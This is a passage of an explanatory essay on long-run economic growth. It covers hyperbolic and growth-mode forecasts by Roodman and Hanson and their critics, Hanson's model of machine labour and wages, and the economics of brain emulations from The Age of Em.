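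For each observation, Roodman also fitted the model using only the data before it, then compared the observation with simulated futures. World product in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of what the earlier data implied, while the four observations since 1990 were all low. The smooth curve he drew through his data, which rises in proportion to (2047 − t)^−1.79, grows by about 5% a year between 2000 and 2019. World product doubled in those years, growing by 3.7% a year.

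The method gives quite different dates for other series. For population alone, the median explosion is in 2175, and for output per head, the fit is so poor that the typical simulated history explodes by 6600 B.C.

### How much of the ancient record is measurement?

Ben Garfinkel, in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, doubted that the record can support any of these curves. Everyone agrees that growth rose around the industrial revolution, so any regression that includes that period will show acceleration, whatever the cause. Kremer's theory differs from others in predicting that growth was already accelerating before then, but the figures for those earlier centuries are partly guesses.

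The sources support him. Roodman notes that rival estimates of past population seldom differ by more than 30%, but that they aren't independent, because each author copied or adjusted earlier figures. The uncertainty ranges he borrowed from a historical land-use database are ±25% for 1700, ±75% for A.D. 1 and ±100% for 10,000 B.C. The standard population figures for 4000, 3000, 2000, 1000 and 500 B.C. are 7, 14, 27, 50 and 100 million. Each is almost exactly double the one before, so they look more like the product of a rule of thumb than a series of measurements.

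The output figures are worse, because De Long calculated them from population growth. Roodman objects that De Long took the relationship from a period when countries were escaping Malthusian conditions and applied it to one when they were stuck in them. De Long's method also fits poorly with estimates that the economic historian Angus Maddison later published. Maddison estimated that income per head fell from $467 to $453 between A.D. 1 and 1000, then rose to $566 by 1500. De Long's method gives a rise from $404 to $494 by 1000 and a much smaller one, to $512, by 1500. Roodman used Maddison's figures instead, and dropped the fourfold allowance for new goods because goods had improved before 1800 too. But he had to assume subsistence income in 10,000 B.C. and fill most of the gaps before 1500 by letting income rise with population, so his series isn't independent of population either.

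There is hardly any evidence for the hunting era. Hanson's figure of half a million people around 750,000 B.C. came from a 1984 paper in which Kenneth Weiss multiplied an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres by 0.28 people per square kilometre, but the product is actually 9.65 million. When Roodman asked about it, Weiss assumed that the paper contained an error. With the corrected figure, the human population would have shrunk by more than half between 750,000 B.C. and 10,000 B.C., a period that Hanson fitted with steady exponential growth. The figure of 10,000 people two million years ago is also uncertain, because the genetic evidence behind it concerns only the ancestors of people now living.

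Hanson's drafts show how such figures can change the fit. In the March 2000 version, as Finney quoted it, Hanson fitted a sum of five exponentials with doubling times of 515,000, about 137,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. (The quoted table prints the second as 13K, but the speed-ups beside it imply 137,000.) When Hanson replaced the prehistoric numbers, the first two exponentials merged, as they did in the CES version, but the other three stayed the same. The fit is therefore stable where the data did not change, but the earlier modes, and therefore the forecast of a doubling time in weeks, depend on a few speculative figures.

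### Comparing the two curves

The data since 10,000 B.C. can at least show which curve is closer to the accepted estimates. The table gives average doubling times in years, calculated from Roodman's series, his smooth hyperbola and Hanson's three-mode CES curve.

| Period | Roodman's estimates | Hyperbola ending in 2047 | Hanson's CES curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 B.C. | 15,000 | 3,600 | 14,000 |
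| 5000 B.C.–A.D. 1 | 950 | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| A.D. 1–1000 | 1,600 | 580 | 910 |
| 1000–1700 | 410 | 250 | 520 |
| 1700–1913 | 76 | 87 | 52 |
| 1913–2019 | 22 | 26 | 17 |

Before 1700, Hanson's curve is much closer to the estimates than the hyperbola is. Estimated growth jumps around 5000 B.C. and then shows no clear acceleration for some 6,000 years. It slowed between the second and third rows, whereas on the hyperbola it would have nearly tripled. After 1700 the hyperbola fits better, although much of Hanson's error there comes from the allowance for new goods in the data he used. The comparison is a weak test because Hanson's curve has eight adjustable parameters and the hyperbola only three, and because both men relied on largely the same population figures for the period after 10,000 B.C.

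Garfinkel's regression also gives some support to separate jumps. Using population data up to 1700, he estimated φ at between about −0.2 and 0.5, which is compatible with plain exponential growth. He put little weight on this estimate because the data are so poor. He favoured jumps mainly because farming and industrial societies differ in so many ways at once, including energy sources, schooling, transport, finance and organised research. He thought a formula in which faster growth comes mainly from having more people left out most of what economic historians write about.

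*Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, by the research group AI Impacts, tests without a fitted curve whether world product has ever doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many. On a hyperbola with φ = 0.55, each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the one before, so this should never happen. It seems to have happened twice, between 10,000 and 4000 B.C. and again between 4000 and 3000 B.C., though AI Impacts warns of an error in its spreadsheet, and the later case depends on the population estimates of 7 and 14 million. The industrial revolution doesn't qualify. The result resembles Hanson's fit, in which farming arrived sharply and industry gradually.

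The record looks like a jump followed, much later, by a long acceleration, so neither separate jumps nor one continuous acceleration describes all of it. Two transitions are also too few to show what transitions are generally like. A third could bring a growth mode ten times or a thousand times as fast as the one before it, and either would be consistent with the record.

### What steady growth since 1900 implies

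Roodman accepts that richer models explain the industrial revolution and the recent slowdown better than his does. He replied to Garfinkel that growth may well accelerate in episodes, but that the possibility of a singularity depends on whether φ is above zero, not on whether it equals Kremer's value of 1. He also argues that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. If output feeds back into every input, including population and technology, standard models have the instability that Solow objected to, so economists get steady growth by assuming that something outside the model grows steadily. Population is the most natural candidate, yet its growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s without an obvious effect on the growth of output per head. Roodman therefore couldn't rule out that the steady period is a century-long pause.

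Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, keeps Kremer's mechanism and explains why the acceleration stopped. More ideas raised output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. Around 1880 the richest countries went through the demographic transition, after which families had fewer children as they grew richer. Higher output no longer led to more people, which broke the feedback loop. Growth in the leading economies has been roughly constant since about 1900, at around 2% a year per head, because a growing number of researchers has offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. On this account, the hyperbola stopped fitting after 1960 because one of its assumptions was no longer true, and growth should not accelerate again unless something else closes the loop. Davidson suggests that AI systems could close it by doing the work that a larger population would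 have done.

This seems to be the best explanation, but it makes the hyperbola much less useful as a forecast. If the loop has been broken for more than a century, a curve fitted to the years when it worked can't predict when the next explosion will come. That would depend on when machines can replace researchers and workers, which can't be estimated from Bronze Age population figures.

Under Hanson's reading, growth is steady once a mode matures, and that steadiness is little evidence about the next mode. Holden Karnofsky, replying to Garfinkel on Cold Takes, wanted to answer the objection that transformative AI this century would break a pattern of constant growth and so needs exceptional proof. He argued that there is no such pattern over the long run if growth has changed pace before, whether smoothly or in jumps. He conceded that his case would be somewhat weaker with jumps alone, and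 thought that perfect data might show a mixture. Garfinkel didn't really disagree, and thought that a history with two jumps would still make another jump more likely than not.

### The forecasts in 2026

| Forecast | Predicted | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Infinite population in November 2026 | Wrong |
| Hanson, best hyperbola | Infinite output in 2004 | Wrong |
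| Hanson, sample dates for a new mode | 1963, 1976, 1996 | Passed without one |
| Hanson, remaining sample dates | 2032 to 2162 | Open |
| Johansen and Sornette | Change of regime in 2052 ± 10 | Open |
| Roodman | Median explosion in 2047 | Open, but growth is far below the curve |

Roodman's smooth curve implies that world product should now be growing at more than 8% a year, but it is growing at about 3%. The curve also implies a 67% rise since 2019, while seven years of 3% growth amount to 23%. Restarting the curve from the actual, lower level of output moves the predicted explosion to about 2052. Hanson's fits also overestimate growth, though by less. His sum of exponentials implies growth of almost 5% a year and his CES curve almost 6%, compared with perhaps 3.7% when De Long's allowance for new goods is added to measured growth.

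Other extrapolated dates have also been wrong. Johansen and Sornette expected the Dow Jones index to reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020 and 100,000 in 2026. It passed 36,000 in 2021 and 40,000 in 2024, and ended 2025 below 50,000. Davidson observes that world growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 B.C., 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. If the intervals had kept shrinking in the same proportion, growth would have reached 30% in the 1940s.

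Hanson's record is harder to score because he gave so many dates. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) put the move to fast growth about 150 years away, but in a mailing-list post the same month he expected a new mode within about fifty years. In May 2000 he cited predictions by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil that a desktop computer would match the raw computing power of a brain in the mid-2020s. He added that computers might then replace most human labour, and that in formal models the economy's doubling time fell to a year or so. The mid-2020s have come without any such speed-up.

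These misses count against the hyperbola more than against growth modes, because a hyperbola implies a growth rate for every year and actual growth has fallen short of it for decades. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds the same shortfall in the version of De Long's data that makes no allowance for new goods. In that version, acceleration slowed over the twentieth century and reversed in its last decades. The paper also shows that the implied date of the explosion depends heavily on the period chosen. Growth between A.D. 500 and 1000 implies an explosion around 2100, while growth between 1300 and 1950 implies one in the late twentieth century.

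A missed sample date is much weaker evidence against growth modes, because Hanson never claimed that a transition had to come on any of those dates. In the transition he simulated, the first changes in growth are too small for any statistical office to distinguish from noise. Growth of 3% in 2026 is therefore compatible with a jump in 2032 or with no jump at all. This means ordinary growth can't refute the theory, but also that output figures would give almost no warning of a jump if the theory were true.

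## What happens to growth and wages when machines can do human work?

Hanson's growth modes suggest how fast the economy might grow in a new era, but not what would cause that growth. In his June 1998 essay, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he found it hard to see how any single technology could produce it. By the end of September he had a model in which machines able to do human work did.

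### The return on the worst investment

The essay starts with the choice between consuming resources and using them to make more capital, which for Hanson includes skills and knowledge as well as machines. Investors fund the best projects first and continue until the next one pays too little to be worth the wait. The return on the last project they accept sets the market rate of return.

Hanson argued that to raise growth much, a technology has to improve even the worst project that anyone still undertakes, so it has to improve almost every kind of capital. If it improves only the good projects, the extra profit mostly disappears in races to be first. For example, Microsoft's hold on operating systems gave it many attractive investments, but rival firms had earlier competed hard for that position because they expected such profits.

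Leaving aside one parameter for attitudes to risk, which Hanson sets to 1, his model is

r = p + g  
r = i × R  
g + n = s × R

Here r is the return investors require, p their impatience (3% a year), g the growth of consumption per head and n population growth. R is the total return on the worst project, i is the part of it that the investor receives, and s is the fraction of capital used to make more capital. Dividing the third equation by the second gives a savings ratio, x = s/i = (g + n)/r, and then

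total growth = x(p − n)/(1 − x)

Hanson's appendix presents nearly the same formula as a measure of growth per head, but it matches his table only if it measures total growth. For 1995 he used 2% growth per head and 1.4% population growth, which makes the return r 5% and the ratio x 68%. With the same population growth, total growth would be 6.4% at a ratio of 80%, 14% at 90% and 158% at 99%. At low ratios, better technology mostly leads people to save more, and their impatience keeps returns and growth low. Near 100% they have little more to save, so better technology raises the return instead, and the world's wealth then limits growth.

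Hanson estimated ratios of 13% for 1750, 34% for 1825, 50% for 1905 and 68% for 1995. A straight line through them reaches 100% near 2150, hence his "century and a half". The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that this left three usable data points, since Hanson had called the 1750 figure very crude. He added that people might save more just because plagues and monarchs were less likely to take their savings. Hanson did not dispute that the extrapolation was problematic, and said he was already working on sums of exponentials instead. The trend has since reversed, and the ratio is now about 60%, with output growing at 3% a year and population at a little under 1%.

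His argument about bottlenecks has held up better. If electricity cost almost nothing to produce, consumers would still pay for its transport, which makes up most of the price. Computers were getting cheaper quickly, but training people to understand both computers and a particular business was not. But labour is an input to almost every project, so cheap machine labour would improve even the worst ones.

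### A growth model with machine labour

Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced the new model on a mailing list on 30 September. In the revised paper, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from the production function

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is now the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. Labour is L = H + U, the work of people plus the work of machines that can replace them, for instance brain emulations. Ordinary computers make workers more productive, while a unit of U simply does the work of one more person. Both kinds of machine cost the same price P, which falls at a fixed rate.

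The exponents 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02 add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71%. Hanson chose diminishing returns because without them the model has no steady growth rate.

Write y for the growth rate of output, a for that of technology, h for that of the human population and d for the rate at which computer prices fall. Investors add ordinary capital until it earns the going rate of interest, so in steady growth K grows at y. They spend a constant share of output on computers, which keep getting cheaper, so M grows at y + d. Adding up the growth rates, each weighted by its exponent, gives y = a + αh + βy + γ(y + d), or

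y = (a + αh + γd) / (1 − β − γ)

Once machine labour is worth building, births no longer limit the supply of labour. L then grows at y + d as well, and the formula becomes

y = (a + (α + γ)d) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson assumed that technology grows 1% a year, population grows 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of 34.7% a year. Before machine labour, output grows at (1 + 0.375 + 0.69)/0.48, or 4.3% a year, and doubles every 16 years. With machine labour, it grows at (1 + 9.36)/0.23, or 45% a year, and doubles every 18 months. The 45% is a continuous rate, equivalent to a rise of 57% from one year to the next.

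The top of the fraction is now about five times as large, because rapidly improving computers do the work of labour as well as their own. The bottom is about half as large, because labour has become something an economy can accumulate. Together, these changes make growth about ten times as fast.

Hanson expected readers to find this implausible, so he cited an early draft of his work on growth modes. The draft's median prediction was that the world economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025, which has not happened.

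### Why wages rise first and fall later

Before machines replace any workers, the wage is a fixed fraction of output per person. With Hanson's numbers, the wage rises by 2.8% a year, partly because computers get cheaper.

Meanwhile the price of a machine worker is falling. Its owner has to earn enough to cover interest on the purchase and the machine's loss of value as newer ones get cheaper. At 5% interest, together these come to about 40% of the price each year. A machine that costs $1 million would have to earn $400,000 a year, so nobody builds one to replace a worker paid $40,000. At $100,000 it breaks even. From then on, competition makes the wage fall with the price of the machine. Two years later the machine costs $50,000 and the job pays $20,000, and after ten years the job pays $1,250.

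Wages would fall a little later than this if interest rates rose. Under the rule in the June essay, investors would require a return of about 6% before the change and 46% after it, because they would expect to be much richer soon. A machine would then have to earn about 80% of its price instead of 40%, which would offset two years of falling prices. The savings ratio would rise from 74% to 97%, so machine labour is the kind of technology sought in the essay.

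The number of machine workers grows at y + d, or about 80% a year, and doubles every ten months. In ten years output grows 90-fold and the number of machines about 2,900-fold, so output per worker, human or machine, falls to 1/32 of its starting level. Hanson called this Malthusian, although investors can add machine workers far faster than people can have children.

People who own capital can still get richer even as their wages fall. Suppose someone earns $40,000 a year in wages and $4,000 from a constant share of the world's capital. In steady growth, the capital income rises in line with output. Their total income falls to about $29,000 after two and a half years, recovers to $45,000 after five, and reaches about $360,000 after ten, with almost none of it from work. Someone with the same job and no capital earns $1,250 a year by then.

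Whether people in general would gain therefore depends on who owns the machines, which Hanson's model doesn't determine. He says only that income per person can rise quickly if people keep a constant fraction of capital. In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015) built a model in which, under some conditions, people who lose good work can no longer buy what the machines make. Everyone then ends up worse off in the long run unless a government redistributes income.

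### Jobs that stay human

Some customers may pay for service from a real person, if only for the status. Suppose such jobs keep a fifth of labour's original share, or 5% of output. Growth then falls from 45% to 31%, and output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

This affects wages much more than growth. Human workers again receive a fixed fraction of output, so their pay rises by almost 30% a year. Pay starts from a lower level because labour's share has dropped from 25% to 5%, but at that rate it returns to its previous level in about five and a half years. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport and religious services as work that might stay human. They also point out that cars did not push spending on horses towards zero, although economists cannot predict from theory what people will pay for old-fashioned services.

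### Learning by doing

In the model described so far, technology improves at rates set from outside. When a reader, Doug Bailey, asked in October 1998 whether growth should feed back into technology, Hanson replied that he had left this out to avoid being accused of having "cooked" the speed-up. The revised paper includes a version in which technology improves with experience. Each doubling of total past output raises general technology by about 17%, and each doubling of accumulated experience with computers cuts their price by about 46%.

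In steady growth, A then grows at φy and computer prices fall at ψ(y + d), where φ = 0.23 and ψ = 0.89 measure the speed of learning. (The paper has a misprint here that leaves out the d, but its final formula is right.) Substituting these into the growth equation gives

y = αh / (1 − β − φ − γ/(1 − ψ))

Hanson picked φ and ψ to reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time, which makes the denominator about 0.09, already close to zero. If machines take over work worth 0.9% of output, human labour's share falls from 0.25 to 0.241, the denominator shrinks to about 0.006, and output doubles every 13 months. At a share of 0.24 the denominator is negative, and growth keeps accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate. Without learning, the same fall in labour's share from 0.25 to 0.241 only shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 14.

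The formula is as sensitive as the ones Solow complained about. Steady growth ends when computers' share of output reaches about 3% if ψ is 0.89, but the limit rises to over 5% if ψ is 0.8. Nobody knows the speed of learning precisely enough to choose between these values, so the threshold is not much use as a forecast, but it does show why Hanson could call his main result conservative.

### When machines take over one job at a time

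In the basic model, machines become able to do every job at the same time. Hanson's second model instead ranks a continuous range of jobs by how much better people are at them than computers. At any moment, computers do every job below a certain point in the ranking, and people do every job above it. The human wage equals what a computer earns multiplied by the human advantage in the job at that point.

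As computers get cheaper, the border between human and machine work moves into jobs where people have a greater advantage. Wages rise if the human advantage at that border grows faster than computers' earnings fall. If that advantage has a maximum, wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices, but they could keep rising if it has no maximum and rises steeply enough.

Computers could still take over jobs quickly. Hanson supposed that the human advantage is three times as large in the job three quarters of the way along the range as in the job one quarter of the way. If output per person grows by 22% a year, computers go from doing 25% of jobs to 75% in four years. If it grows by only 3% a year, this takes just under six years. At a constant interest rate, wages fall by about a quarter with the faster growth and by 60% with the slower growth.

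A third version, which treats software and education separately from other capital, gives similar results. Wages also decline steadily to zero in Susskind's *A Model of Technological Unemployment* (2017), where a new kind of capital keeps taking over tasks.

### How much the 45% depends on cheaper computers

Hanson's formula makes it easy to change one assumption at a time.

| Case | Growth of output | Doubling time | Wages |
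|---|---|---|---|
| No machine labour | 4.3% | 16 years | rise 2.8% a year |
| Machines do all jobs | 45% | 18 months | halve every 2 years |
| Jobs worth 5% of output stay human | 31% | 27 months | drop, then rise 30% a year |
| Machines do all jobs, but computer prices halve only every 4 years | 25% | 34 months | halve every 4 years |
| Machines do all jobs, but computer prices stop falling | 4.3% | 16 years | constant |

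In the last case, growth without machine labour would be 2.9%, so the machines raise it by only half. Most of the tenfold speed-up therefore comes from assuming that computers keep improving at their historical rate after they take over the economy. Hanson thought this assumption cautious, because an economy growing ten times as fast would presumably also do more research. But hardware could also reach physical limits, which would make the rapid growth temporary.

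Hanson also assumed that machines are available the moment someone pays for them. A fixed delay of six months would not change the 45%, because every stock would grow at the same rate, six months later. A limit on how quickly chip factories and power stations can expand would matter more, since the machine population has to double every ten months. In June Hanson had warned that slow physical processes could hold up fast ones. The September model largely rules this out, because its production function has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so a shortage of one input cannot cap output.

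Computing power has been growing at about that pace. According to Trammell and Korinek, the total computing capacity of Nvidia's chips has doubled roughly every ten months for six years. But American spending on information-processing equipment was still below 2% of output in 2024, and even very fast growth in so small a part of the economy adds little to total output.

The model has no explicit term for land or energy, but its exponents add up to only 0.77, which has the same effect as including a fixed input that receives 23% of income. Trammell and Korinek put the actual share of natural resources below 5%. By that measure Hanson was cautious. Raising his three exponents by a fifth, to a total of 0.92, cuts the new doubling time to less than six months. He was less cautious about substitution. If the elasticity of substitution between land or energy and other inputs is below 1, its share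 of income rises as machines multiply, and its scarcity eventually stops growth.

Finally, Hanson acknowledged that he had not considered new kinds of jobs, which have mattered a great deal in the past. Elliott (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Work*, recalls that about 80% of workers were in farming two centuries ago and only a few per cent are now, because the others, or their children, moved to different work. In Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), *The Race between Man and Machine*, new tasks that suit people can offset automation indefinitely, unless capital becomes so cheap relative to wages that firms automate everything. But a new job protects wages only if machines cannot do it as cheaply, and Hanson's machines can do anything a person can. Trammell and Korinek likewise argue that human abilities are finite, so machines that had all of them could do the new jobs too.

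### Do wages have to fall?

Hanson's most contested result is that wages fall, and it depends on more than machines being able to do every job. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have exactly the same skills as the existing population and land is not scarce, wages return to their old level once investors have supplied the extra workers with equipment. If land is scarce, wages stay lower because each worker has less land.

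Wages can also fall when land isn't scarce if robots improve quickly enough. In a model that Trammell and Korinek based partly on Hanson's, investors can use capital either as equipment for workers or as robots. When robots get better, investors move capital out of equipment, leaving human workers with less to work with. To find the growth rate of wages, multiply the growth rate of robot productivity by equipment's share of income, then subtract the result from the rate of general technological progress. With an equipment share of one third and robots improving at Hanson's 34.7% a year, general technology would have to improve by more than 11.6% a year to keep wages from falling. At Hanson's 1% rate of general technological progress, wages fall by more than 10% a year.

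All of this assumes that a machine worker is a perfect substitute for a person. If the two are good but imperfect substitutes, each extra machine makes human work slightly more valuable. Trammell and Korinek show that if only capital improves and land takes a fixed share of income, wages rise in the long run when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1 divided by land's share. That threshold is 20 with a land share of 5%, and still about 4.3 with the 23% implicit in Hanson's model.

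Both numbers are far above today's elasticity of at most 1. Machines could therefore become good enough substitutes for people to speed up growth and push labour's share of income towards zero without lowering the average wage in the long run. Hanson's conclusion about growth thus holds under weaker assumptions than his conclusion about wages, which needs machines that are almost interchangeable with people. Even if average pay rises, workers whose own skills are easy to replace may lose.

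### Elliott's model of tasks passing to capital

Stuart Elliott of Carnegie Mellon University was also working on this in the late 1990s, when Hanson was. He spent 1997–98 as a fellow of the Russell Sage Foundation, a social science funder. The foundation's profile, *Stuart W. Elliott*, describes a project on whether computers could reproduce human work skills in the coming decades, and how that would affect production and employment. The resulting model, in *Computer Technology, Human Labor, and Long-Run Economic Growth*, transfers tasks from people to physical capital and calculates the growth that follows from different levels of computer ability. Under plausible assumptions, growth is well above that of the past century. Elliott starts from what computers can do, whereas in Hanson's model machines spread when their price falls far enough.

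Another version of *Computer Technology, Human Labor, and Long-Run Economic Growth* has three models. In the simplest, all workers are alike. Over the next few decades, output grows much faster than it has in industrial countries, wages grow more slowly than output, and labour's share of income falls. The second model has two types of worker with fixed differences in skill. Output and average wages grow about as fast as in the first model, but the gap between the two types widens greatly. In the third, sectors of the economy have different skill requirements, and near-term growth is again similar.

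In all three, scarce resources and differences in skill hardly slow growth over the next few decades, but they reduce it substantially in the long run. Hanson's 45% is a long-run rate, calculated as if the economy had already settled into its new pace. If Elliott is right about when these limits take effect, they would lower Hanson's figure without preventing the acceleration that leads up to it.

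## What would an economy of brain emulations look like?

In Hanson's equations, a machine worker is a unit of labour whose price keeps falling. He also spent more than twenty years describing one kind of machine worker, the brain emulation, or em. An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and work as that person would. Hanson worked out the basic economics in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an article for the futurist magazine *Extropy* in which he called ems "uploads". He connected ems to his growth modes in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 essay in *IEEE Spectrum*, and described their whole society in a book, *The Age of Em* (2016).

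### Skilled workers from a factory

Hanson assumed in 1994 that human-level artificial intelligence might be very hard to design. Programmers can move a program to a new kind of computer without understanding how the program works, if they know the language it uses. Similarly, scientists who could model each small part of a brain and record how the parts connect could run the whole brain on a computer without knowing how it thinks.

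In 2008 Robin Hanson guessed that the first brain emulation, or em, might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. A copy needs no childhood or schooling because it starts with everything the original knows, so factories could produce skilled labour.

Hanson illustrated what this does to pay with the example of a contract lawyer. Suppose human lawyers earn $100,000 a year, an em's hardware and power cost $5,000, and one em lawyer would find life worth living on $6,000. An investor offers to lend her the money to make a copy of herself. She agrees, because the copy could repay the loan and still be glad to exist. Investors keep making this offer as long as the job pays more than $6,000, so pay falls to about that level. An em lawyer who insists on $20,000 finds no work, and a large share of all lawyers are copies of the one who accepted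 the offer. Only a few ems need to think as she does, as long as there are enough of them that they can't all agree to keep wages up.

In the book, Hanson estimated that almost all wages would fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once scans of 1,000 people were competing for jobs and there were 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. Most of that pay would go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. With a population of a trillion, an average clan would have about a billion members. Hanson expected the originals to be as exceptional as Olympic champions or heads of state, because employers who could copy anyone would choose the best.

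Most ems in the book are short-lived copies called spurs, which start work in the morning and end or retire when the task is done. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), gives the example of a surgeon who has had one good night's sleep. The hospital saves the surgeon's rested state, runs a copy until it gets tired, deletes that copy and starts another from the saved state. Hanson estimated that spurs cut labour costs by a factor of two or three, though they learn nothing lasting from their work. He expected ems to regard the end of a spur much as people regard forgetting what happened at a party, because ems who could not see it that way would leave few copies.

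An em on subsistence pay could still live in a beautiful virtual house and never go hungry, because simulated luxuries cost little. But Hanson expected ems to work perhaps twelve hours a day, which would leave limited time to enjoy them. He also expected wages to make up a growing share of world income, whereas in most models of automation that share falls. The difference is largely one of labeling, because an em would spend most of its wage renting hardware from owners of capital.

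### Fast minds in hot cities

The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so one em at 1,000 times human speed costs about as much as 1,000 ems at human speed. Hanson took 1,000 times human speed as typical, give or take a factor of four. An em that wants a physical body as quick as its mind needs a proportionally smaller one, about a millimetre or two tall at the typical speed.

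Distance also matters more to faster ems. A person takes about a tenth of a second to react, and an em at 1,000 times human speed takes a tenth of a millisecond. Light can travel 15 kilometres and back in that time, so two such ems can talk without a noticeable delay only if they are within 15 kilometres of each other. A physical journey across a city feels 1,000 times as long to them as it does to a person.

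Ems would therefore crowd together. In *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), Hanson noted that doubling a city's population today raises output per person by about 10% but also raises the costs of traffic congestion by 34%. Ems would keep the benefit and avoid most of the congestion by meeting in virtual reality, so most of them might live in a handful of enormous cities. He also observed that a farming village had roughly the square of the population of a forager band, and a modern city has roughly the square of the population of a village. If the pattern held, em communities would have populations of about a trillion, but he based it on three numbers and offered no mechanism for it.

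The main physical problem is heat. In 1994 Hanson calculated that a body 7 millimetres tall with a mind 260 times as fast as a person's would use about 16 watts. He imagined billions of these ems in one high-rise building, but even one billion would need 16 gigawatts, about the output of sixteen large nuclear reactors. By 2016 he assumed computers that waste far less energy, but cooling pipes still fill about half the volume of his cities, bringing in ice slurry and taking out near-boiling water.

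### Why output would double every month

In 2008 Hanson still saw machine labour as the best candidate for a technology that would improve almost every part of the economy. Even a revolution in manufacturing would have little effect on the economy as a whole, because manufacturing was less than a tenth of American output.

He now pictured his ranking of jobs as a landscape, highest where people have the greatest advantage over machines. Machines do everything below sea level, and the water rises as they become cheaper or more capable. People lose the flooded tasks, but their remaining tasks become more valuable because the machine work that goes with them is cheap. Mass-produced cars, for example, lowered the pay of saddle makers and raised that of machinists and designers. So far, the gain in value has usually outweighed the loss of tasks. Ems would change that because they have nearly the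 same strengths and weaknesses as people. In this landscape, a huge number of tasks lie on a plateau just above the water, and a small further rise floods them all.

Hanson gave three reasons why growth would then accelerate. Factories can make workers much faster than people can raise and educate them, and he thought this alone could double or quadruple growth rates. The other two reasons come from his growth model, in which machine workers get cheaper as computers do, and computers improve faster as the economy uses more of them.

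In *Brain Emulation Economies* he relied mainly on the first reason. Because factories can make ems as fast as they make machines, a shortage of workers no longer causes diminishing returns to capital. As long as land and raw materials are plentiful, the economy can grow by making more of everything. His 1998 model was less optimistic because its returns diminished even when all inputs grew together.

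The growth rate of such an economy depends on how quickly it can reproduce its own equipment. Hanson estimated in the book that machine shops and factories take one to three months to produce machines like their own. He also cited a 3D printer that can make half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks. He estimated from his growth modes that the economy would double every week to month, and he used one month for the rest of the book. A typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed, so a month would feel like 83 years to it, and the economy would seem to grow more slowly than today's economy does to people.

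Bryan Caplan, Hanson's fellow economist at George Mason, called this the book's "single craziest claim" in a 2016 post on Econlib. He expected zoning rules, scarce materials and any task that ems did badly to slow growth, and would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. In a follow-up exchange on Econlib, Hanson answered that the same reasoning would have ruled out farming and industry, and that a single city or nation without these obstacles might quickly dominate the world. Caplan replied that monthly doubling would require overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks, and he put the chance of it at one in a million, even if ems arrived.

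One in a million seems far too confident, given that growth has sped up enormously before. But Hanson's estimate is for workshops, and an economy also needs buildings, power stations and chip plants. A rich country's capital stock is worth roughly three years of its output, so even if the country reinvested everything it produced, its economy would take about two years to double. To double monthly, each unit of capital would have to produce about 25 times as much. With the production function used earlier for the Solow model, that takes 125 times as many workers per unit of capital. Ems might be cheap enough for this, but their hardware is capital too, and it isn't obvious that a power station could use that many workers.

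### Living off property

Humans cannot live on a wage that only covers an em's hardware, so nearly all humans retire and live off their land, shares and patents. Someone whose $10,000 of savings doubled every month would have about $41 million after a year. Hanson called such people marginal, which Caplan thought strange because workers don't dominate the shareholders they work for.

In 1994 Hanson advised readers to prepare by diversifying their wealth, and even selling shares of their future wages while these were still worth something. He argued that governments should tax ems rather than ban them, and give the revenue to those who would otherwise lose. He noted in a footnote that, counting each copy separately, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

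Ems might also take human property. Hanson hoped they would not, because they would depend on the same laws and financial system as humans, and because their own retirees would be as slow and vulnerable as humans. Ems that could no longer compete with younger ones would retire by running more slowly, which would make their savings last longer.

Caplan objected that thousands of years pass for ems in one human year. He calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance would be around 40% a year. That assumes about 100 generations a year. At Hanson's typical em speed, with 25 years to a generation, there would be 40, and the chance would fall to 18%. The 0.5% is made up, and 18% a year is still high. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what happens after the em era, which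 he expected to last a year or two.

### One assumption and many forecasts

Hanson makes hundreds of forecasts in the book, including how ems might swear. He assumes one new technology, cheap ems, and asks what widely accepted theories in economics, physics and other fields imply about a world with it. Where theory leaves a detail open, he picks a likely value or a simple one, and he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. In *My Questions For Bryan*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he asked critics to judge how well his forecasts follow from standard theory, assuming cheap ems, rather than whether ems are likely or desirable.

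As evidence that forecasting can work, he cited a 1967 book, *The Year 2000*, whose forecasts about computers and communication were 80% correct, and a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins about life a century later. But Alexander, writing on Slate Star Codex, found only 8 of Watkins's 28 predictions even somewhat correct. Watkins expected, for example, strawberries as large as apples and an alphabet without C, X or Q.

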